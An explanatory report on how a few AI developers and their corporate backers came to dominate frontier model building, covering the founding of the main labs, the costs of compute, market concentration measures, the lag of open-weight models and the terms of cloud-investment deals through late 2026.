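# Concentration of Power in a Few AI Developers and the Rivalry Between Corporate Camps

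## What are the competing camps in AI, and how did they form?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and money, and most of them either belong to a much larger technology firm or rely on one for their computers. This arrangement formed over about twelve years, between Google's purchase of the London start-up DeepMind in January 2014 and the merger of Elon Musk's AI company xAI with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Public debate often conflates two worries about it, that companies in a race may neglect safety and that a handful of firms may gather more power than anyone else can check.

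### Basic concepts

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab needs to train and run a model.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the investor Tunguz. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would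 need about 1,900 years to do this, while 20,000 such chips working together would need about five weeks.

Serving the model requires computation for as long as people use it. The model produces a reply token by token, using about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token reply from the same trillion-parameter model takes one chip two seconds at full capacity. A billion such requests a day would keep about 23,000 chips busy around the clock. Real figures differ, since many current models use only part of their parameters for any one token and chips seldom run at full capacity. In this example, a lab that attracts a large user base needs roughly as many chips to serve it as it needed for the training run.

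Few companies own machines on that scale. Cloud giants such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent them out. Those three controlled 66% of the cloud market in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Big tech’s cloud oligopoly risks AI market concentration*. A camp consists of a lab and the investors, cloud providers, chip suppliers and distributors tied to it by ownership or long-term contracts.

Labs also differ in whether they release their models' trained parameters. Some keep the parameters on machines they control and sell access to the model. Others release open weights, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that anyone can download some of the most powerful AI systems in the world.

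### How the labs came about

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put between $400 million and $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, but analysts told the *Financial Times* that Google had offered better terms, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by the Swiss university USI.

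Musk was an early investor in DeepMind (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). Google's ownership of the company did not reassure him. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost definitely develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public through a lawsuit between the two men and OpenAI's own posts. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, "could create an AGI dictatorship", as two of OpenAI's founders put it in a later email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do almost any intellectual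 task at least as well as people.) Altman wrote that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits.

The new lab was OpenAI. Its founding statement of 11 December 2015 described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, the lab promised to share any patents with the world, and donors including Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk insisted on the larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to emails that OpenAI released (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit ultimately raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

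That money fell far short of what the research needed. In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained the problem to Musk in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. Until recently, a large cluster of chips had let a lab run more experiments but not finish one big experiment faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment, and the smallest cluster with which a lab could compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. A month later Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had around 100,000.

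Everyone involved agreed that OpenAI would need a for-profit arm, but they fell out over who would run it. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. The others refused because giving one person unilateral control of the technology would go against OpenAI's mission. Musk proposed merging OpenAI with his car company, Tesla, and resigned as co-chair in February 2018. OpenAI published this account and the supporting emails while Musk was suing it, so it may have chosen emails that helped its case, though they were written at the time of the dispute.

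In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit. In July, less than four years after OpenAI's founding statement about freedom from financial obligations, Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) explained that its work "requires a lot of capital for computational power". Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology, in what Microsoft (2019) called an "exclusive computing partnership".

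Anthropic came next, founded by a group that had left OpenAI. The *Financial Times* called them a breakaway group led by OpenAI's former head of AI safety, Dario Amodei (Waters and Kruppa, 2021, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*). Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding for "computationally-intensive research" on systems that people can steer and interpret, with Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela as president. In an interview transcript published by Fortune, *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei explained the group's departure by naming two beliefs its members held more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models keep improving, almost without limit, as a lab adds more compute. The second was that compute alone does not give a model good values, so safety needs work of its own.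 A lab that acts on the first belief has to grow, and by September 2023 Anthropic had raised billions from Google, the software company Salesforce and Amazon.

Musk started xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July. Its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", and it hired staff from DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla. McBride (2023) reported that Musk had hinted for months at an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In a memo on the purchase, quoted by Scientific American, Musk dwelt on the "immense amounts of power and cooling" that data centres need. SpaceX's satellites were part of a plan to put such centres in orbit. More immediately, the merger gave xAI access to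 SpaceX's capital, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began with people who did not want to leave the technology to an existing lab. The evidence for distrust is strongest in OpenAI's case, because Altman wrote privately, more than six months before the launch, that someone other than Google should get there first. The line about a dictatorship is weaker evidence, since two colleagues attributed that fear to Musk after OpenAI was founded. Amodei gave a milder explanation in a public interview, where he spoke of the trust within the departing group and said little about the people they left. Musk's break with OpenAI was at least as much about who would be in charge as about how the lab behaved. All of these founders also had reason to present a commercial venture as a matter of principle.

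The need for a rich partner is easier to establish because the funding is on record. That need also blurred the divisions between the original camps. Google, which OpenAI's founders had set out to counter, backed Anthropic, the lab that broke away from OpenAI. Amazon, whose cloud business had pledged money to OpenAI in 2015, also backed Anthropic.

### The main labs in December 2026

Which lab leads depends on the measure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57; Google's best model had 50. On Arena, a website where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top three places and Meta the fourth in the week of 16 to 22 November,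 according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Arena votes measure which answers users prefer rather than how well a model does hard work.

Chinese labs were somewhat behind on both measures. None had a model in Arena's general top twenty that week, and the best Chinese score on the index was 46.

| Lab | Who stands behind it | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A division of Google, which is also a cloud giant | Gemini 4, first on Arena in November |
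| OpenAI | Microsoft since 2019, and other investors | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, second and third on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, among others | Claude Opus 5.5, first on the same index, and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Meta | Itself: the owner of Facebook and Instagram | Muse Wonder, fourth on Arena |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | SpaceX | Grok 4.7, from September 2026 |
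| Moonshot | A Beijing start-up with outside investors | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, the highest Chinese scores on Arena and on the index respectively |
| Alibaba | Itself: a Chinese retailer and cloud company | Qwen4-Max, new on Arena's list for agents (models that carry out tasks) |
| DeepSeek | A company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund | V4.1 Flash, among the best open-weight models in October |
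| Zhipu | A Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University | GLM-5.3, also among the best open-weight models in October |
| Tencent | Itself: the owner of the messaging service WeChat | Hy4, on Arena's lists for agents and web coding |

The date for Grok comes from *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Musk has since said that SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI because President Donald Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026).

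The group of companies that keep their model weights private and sell access is much smaller than ten. The newsletter Interconnects counted only four substantive providers of closed models in its review of the open models of 2025.

### Racing and concentrated power

The worry about racing is that each lab moves faster because its rivals may get ahead, and safety work is easy to postpone when a competitor is about to release something better. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, for example, the journalist Murgia (2026) blamed the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic. The feared outcome is an accident or misuse that a more patient developer would have prevented, and it would be bad whichever company caused it.

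The worry about power concerns who owns AI models, who can refuse access to them, and whether customers, courts or governments can resist the owner. It would remain even if every model worked as its maker intended. Competition authorities deal with the economic part. In April 2024 Sarah Cardell, head of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments that Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia had built around AI models. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, told Computer Weekly that more competition would not address the harms that concerned him most.

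A few very large camps now compete closely in AI, which gives grounds to worry about both concentrated power and reckless racing. Either problem could exist without the other, since a single lab without rivals would be unchecked but have nobody to race, and twenty labs of equal strength might race recklessly without any of them dominating.

Remedies for concentrated power can worsen the rivalry between AI companies, and the reverse is also true. Breaking up a camp or funding a new lab leaves each company with less power but adds competitors. A merger, a pact among the leaders or a single government project reduces the number of competitors, and those that remain hold more power. OpenAI's founding is a small example. Its founders responded to Google's strength by creating a competitor, and ten weeks after the launch Musk was urging them to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" because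 DeepMind might get there first.

Open weights put a capable model into many hands, which reduces the power of the companies that sell access, but Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that such models are harder to control and to fit with guardrails. OpenAI's founders seem to have seen this tension. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published on the day of the launch, reproduces their statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

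The conflict is only partial, because a limit that binds every competing lab equally could slow them all without reducing their number. However, it would give new power to whoever writes and enforces it.

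## Why can so few companies build the strongest models?

To build a frontier model, a company needs advanced chips, electricity, skilled researchers, money for training, feedback from users and a way to reach customers. Some of these are much harder to get than others.

### Six barriers to entry

Training a model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens, the example used earlier, takes about 17 million chip-hours if every chip runs at full speed. That costs about $50 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, or $125 million if the chips reach only 40% of full speed. This covers one successful run, and the lab must also pay for staff, small experiments, failed runs and the further training that follows the main run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of improvement to this further training, and puts the data-centre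 investments that AI developers have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars.

The cost of keeping up also rises. Each quarter, the world adds about 2.5 times as much AI computing capacity as it did a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If a company kept buying the same amount, its share of new capacity would fall by 60% in one year and 84% in two.

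Most labs depend on Nvidia for their chips, and the journal American Affairs (2026) describes the company's position as a quasi-monopoly. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own AI chip, the TPU, with the chipmaker Broadcom, which doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in a single quarter of 2026. Labs without their own chips or data centres can rent them, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew that way through long contracts with large cloud providers.

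The chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, estimated the capacity of the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts, that is enough for about 630,000 chips, which could finish the example run in little more than a day. Few companies can secure that much power, and a new power plant or grid connection can take years no matter how much the customer offers to pay.

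Skilled researchers are scarce too, but they can change employers and take what they know with them, as Anthropic's founders did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says many researchers left Meta's AI research group for the French start-up Mistral before Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023. A lab can also learn from a rival without hiring anyone, by training its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

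Feedback from users is harder to copy. When a programmer accepts one suggestion from a model and rejects another, the lab can train on those choices, and a lab with few users gets little of this data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this kind of training as a way for closed labs to gain an advantage over open-weight ones. Many labs could train on the same data, so the barrier exists only because the company that collects it keeps it private.

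Companies that already have customers can distribute their models more easily. Google can add a model to its search engine, and Meta can add one to Instagram. Selling to businesses takes support staff and security certificates as well as a good model. In a survey of developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about difficulties with open models, 27% of respondents chose the cost of infrastructure and 26% chose security, privacy or compliance, while only 17% said the models performed too poorly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open technology, so its finding that open models are hard to deploy runs against its interest.

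Compute looks like the highest of these barriers, but having the most of it does not guarantee the best model. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, yet its Grok models were not among the top five on the Artificial Analysis index in October or the top four on Arena in November. Moonshot, a start-up in China, which has far less compute than the United States, came closer to the leaders than that shortage would suggest.

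### Why high fixed costs favour a few sellers

A lab pays for training once, however many customers it finds. If development costs F, serving one customer for a year costs c, and the lab has N customers, its average cost per customer is F/N + c. If F is $1 billion and c is $50, the average cost is $150 with 10 million customers and $60 with 100 million, so the larger lab can make a profit at a price that would lose the smaller one money.

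Development costs also limit how many labs can survive. If 100 million customers will each pay up to $100 a year and n equal labs share them, each lab's average cost per customer is $50 + $10n, so at most five labs can break even. If development costs rose from $1 billion to $2.5 billion per lab and the number of customers stayed the same, only two could break even.

Price competition can reduce the number of labs further. A lab cannot recover the $1 billion it spent on training by leaving the market, so it is better off selling at any price above $50 than not selling. Labs with identical models would undercut one another until none recovered its training costs. Labs can avoid this if their models differ enough to keep customers loyal, or if so few labs remain that none starts a price war.

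A growing market may hardly change the number of viable labs, because fixed costs can grow with it. If those costs stayed the same, twice as many customers could support twice as many labs. But labs can spend the extra revenue on larger training runs, and if customers then move to the better models, every rival has to spend more as well.

This account fits ordinary software better than AI, because serving AI users is expensive. A fully loaded chip cannot take another request until it finishes one, so an article from Brookings, a US think tank, is wrong to list computing capacity with data and algorithms among the assets that people can share without depleting them. The price of a given level of ability has nevertheless fallen quickly. By Mozilla's figures, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly threefold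 each year.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

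The best recent figures for AI compute are by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage shares, gets 72² + 10² = 5,284 from those two countries. The remaining 18% adds almost nothing if many countries share it and 324 if one country has it all, so the index lies between about 5,280 and 5,610. That is more concentrated than if two countries each held half of the compute. However, these figures show which governments have the chips within reach, and several competing companies own the American share.

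Figures for companies are less complete. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). He may have been thinking of the general cloud market, where the three largest providers had almost exactly that share in 2024. If the three companies have equal shares, they contribute 3 × 22.2², or about 1,480. If one has 40% and the others 13.3% each, they contribute about 1,960. Wheeler's figure is therefore consistent with a market above or below the American threshold.

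Usage follows a different pattern. OpenRouter is a service that routes developers' requests to many companies' models. According to Mozilla, eight of its ten most used models by token volume in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese labs had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses a lab's own app or buys from the lab directly. Market shares are also hard to define when customers use several products. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

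Capability is compared by the gaps between models' scores, not by market share. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On the Artificial Analysis index of 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

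AI looks like an American business with a few very large owners when measured by compute, mostly Chinese and open when measured by usage on OpenRouter, and like a close contest when measured by capability. The closeness of the leaders matters most for racing, while control of compute and customers matters most for concentrated power. Ownership complicates all of these measures. Four equal labs have an HHI, a measure of market concentration, of 2,500, but if one company controls two of them, the true HHI is 3,750.

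### How far behind are open-weight models?

The sooner open-weight models match the best closed ones, the more they weaken the labs' hold on their customers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by finding, for each major open-weight model, when a publicly available closed model first reached the same Artificial Analysis score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

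Similar comparisons for cybersecurity include the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| What was compared | Lag of the best open-weight models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Raschka) | 93 days | December 2026 |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months on average | October 2025 |
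| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |

Three months is probably a low estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The gap is likely smaller on public questions partly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

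Open models have kept pace with the best closed models for more than two years, but they have not clearly narrowed the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up", in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

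A leading lab can earn less from a model when open models catch up quickly. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model and can charge extra for it only until an open model catches up. To recover that cost, the lab must make about $330 million a month above its serving costs if it has three months, or about $140 million a month if it has seven. Customers who don't need the newest model can already switch to an open one. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September trailed the closed leader by three points on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price.

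Open weights do not necessarily mean many independent developers, though. The best American open-weight model in December, Ergo, was 177 days behind and was made by Amazon, one of the cloud giants. The best Chinese ones come from a handful of labs, any of which could stop releasing its weights. These labs also need income. According to Interconnects, the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and in August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

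### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios, based on how interchangeable models will become and how much capital it will take to build a competitive one. The last column of the table adds an observation that would support each scenario.

| Scenario | Conditions | Who gains | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable models, low capital needs | Companies that build and distribute applications | New labs with modest budgets reach the frontier, and prices fall towards the cost of serving |
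| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable models, high capital needs | Owners of infrastructure | Scores and prices converge while fewer companies can afford to train |
| Specialized Frontiers | Lasting differences in particular fields, low capital needs | Companies with private data and deep roots in an industry | Specialist models beat the best general ones in fields such as medicine and stay ahead |
| Big AI | Lasting differences between general models, high capital needs | Frontier labs and large technology companies | The leaders' advantage grows with each generation, and customers keep paying extra for it |

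Gahntz thinks only one of the four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the frontier labs' very high valuations. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios, and every scenario risks excessive concentration somewhere in the industry. Under Generic AI, customers would no longer depend on the labs but would depend on the cloud giants. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most scenarios, such as making it cheaper to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

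The current evidence rules out Generic AI at the frontier, since the cost of keeping up is still rising. It is still unclear whether the best models are becoming interchangeable. The leaders' scores are close together, which points to Brent Crude AI. On expert professional work, however, Mozilla found that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which would mean winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Different scenarios may also hold for different customers, because abilities that were new a year ago are already cheap and widely available, while only a few companies offer the newest ones, and they charge more for them.

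### What would happen in a bust?

If Gahntz is right about valuations, investors in the frontier labs stand to lose heavily in three of the four scenarios. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, argues that the dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first.

American railroads went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). Construction spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the economy. After the crash of 1893, the railroads consolidated until seven groups held about two-thirds of the track. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* compares this history with AI. Like the railroads, AI companies differ in how well they could survive a shortage of capital. Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet,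 Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their investment from profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors. If those investors withdrew, a lab might have to sell itself to a company that could still pay for its compute.

A merger could greatly increase concentration. When firms with market shares a and b merge, the HHI rises by 2ab. In a market of five equal firms, one merger would raise it from 2,000 to 2,800. Under the 2023 guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. They might still let a rival buy a failing lab that would otherwise close. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

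Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use. Investors could again lose heavily, but utilities and infrastructure funds might buy assets cheaply and use them for the next phase of growth. Princeton CITP raises the possibility that open-weight models could outlast the companies that made them and remain available to newcomers. Chips stay useful for less time than railroad track or fibre because newer chips soon make them uncompetitive.

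Wheeler's argument depends on who has cash when prices fall. It would be stronger if investors became reluctant to fund independent labs while the technology giants kept spending, then bought the labs or took control of them in exchange for compute. If the giants had to cut back as sharply as the labs, or if most of the data centres went to new owners who rented them to anyone, the argument would be weaker. SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows that a lab's need for capital can lead to a merger even during a boom, although Musk controlled both companies.

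## What ties the labs to the technology giants, and how separate are the camps?

Google and SpaceX each bought a lab outright. OpenAI and Anthropic remain separate companies but get most of their computing power through long contracts with much larger firms. The terms of those contracts affect how independent the two labs are. Some of the contracts also connect competing companies.

### How a typical deal works

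The fullest public account of these contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to supply information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which they did through September 2024. The FTC blacked out many details and often withheld company names, so readers know that some terms appeared in at least one partnership but not which one.

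By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, according to public reports that the staff collected. In exchange for investing, a technology giant gets shares in the lab or a right to some of its profits, and often a cut of its revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.

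The lab then commits to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, before Amazon's second $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google. FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a giant invests $4 billion, the lab spends $3 billion of it on the giant's cloud, and providing that computing costs the giant $1.8 billion. The giant reports $3 billion in sales, and its net outlay is $2.8 billion (4 − 3 + 1.8) for shares priced at $4 billion.

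The giant also has some protection if the lab fails, because it still owns the data centres. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw their investment and the cloud commitment as linked. One company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one company had said publicly that the two were separate and negotiated by different teams.

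The lab gets discounted computing, help from the giant's engineers and access to the giant's business customers. In 2020, a supercomputer that Microsoft built exclusively for OpenAI was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. The giant can usually sell the lab's models through its own cloud. At least one contract prevented the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the giant's cloud, which also limited the lab's ability to attract customers by offering a better version itself.

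Some giants also gained a say in their partner labs' decisions, or at least advance notice of them. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The giants' rights, and how much they used them, varied between deals.

Technology giants can also learn from their partner labs how to compete with them. At least one giant had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Another described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Labs also help the giants design chips, and at least one giant wanted to ensure that a major lab did not train only on a competitor's chips.

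In the deals the FTC studied, the known spending commitments were about as large as the investments behind them. Commitments have since become much larger than the investments. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, while Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Even if Anthropic spent all of that investment on Amazon's cloud, it would cover only 16% of the commitment, so circular spending explains at most a small part of the deal. Anthropic has to get the rest of the money from customers or other investors.

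### From exclusivity to an open relationship

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has changed more than any other. The exclusive cloud arrangement of 2019 ended in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, so it could offer to supply new computing capacity before OpenAI turned to another provider.

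Microsoft and OpenAI reached a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI's reorganised for-profit company at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The two companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
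| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only through Azure until AGI, except to US national security customers | Through any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Runs through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032, not exclusive |
| Revenue sharing | Continues until an expert panel confirms AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |

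The references to AGI mattered because a great deal of money depended on a technical judgement. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain financially from an early confirmation, and Microsoft from a late one. The April agreement removed most of that conflict by setting an end date for the payments regardless of technical progress.

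In practice, exclusivity was already weakening before the April revision, as OpenAI had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The October agreement had also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A year later, Microsoft's AI chief told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*).

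Microsoft's financial tie to OpenAI has grown even as their contract has loosened. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising. Microsoft now competes with OpenAI, but it would lose one of its largest sources of revenue if OpenAI failed.

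### Who depends on whom in late 2026

Anthropic has spread its dependence over more companies. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must submit before it sells shares to the public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the filing's exhibits include a 12% cap on Amazon's stake and a term that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of shares.

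Chip suppliers have also become lenders and investors. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, finances Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion in notes, a form of debt. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full amount were borrowed and none of it repaid for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. In November 2025, Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

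The table lists the main ties of the American labs, including Microsoft and Amazon, which supply other labs but also train their own models.

| Lab | Owners or large investors | Cloud and data centres | Chips | Main routes to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Google's own | Mainly Google's TPUs | Google search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025) and others | Azure, Amazon, Google and others | Nvidia and others | ChatGPT, Azure and, since April 2026, any other cloud |
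| Anthropic | Amazon (12% at most), Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Amazon, Google, Azure, SpaceX | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, AMD, Nvidia | Its own apps, and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | SpaceX's Colossus sites | Nvidia, with a joint chip factory planned | Grok, the social network X, the coding tool Grok Build |
| Meta | Itself | Largely its own | Nvidia, AMD and its own designs | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
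| Microsoft | Itself | Azure | Nvidia and its own Maia | Copilot, Azure |
| Amazon | Itself | Amazon's own | Its own Trainium, and Nvidia | Amazon's cloud, Alexa |

Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google backs Anthropic while its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon also backs Anthropic while developing Ergo. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab in the table and has invested in one of its larger customers. Chinese companies have similar ties. In 2024 Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models, disclosed that it owned about 36% of Moonshot.

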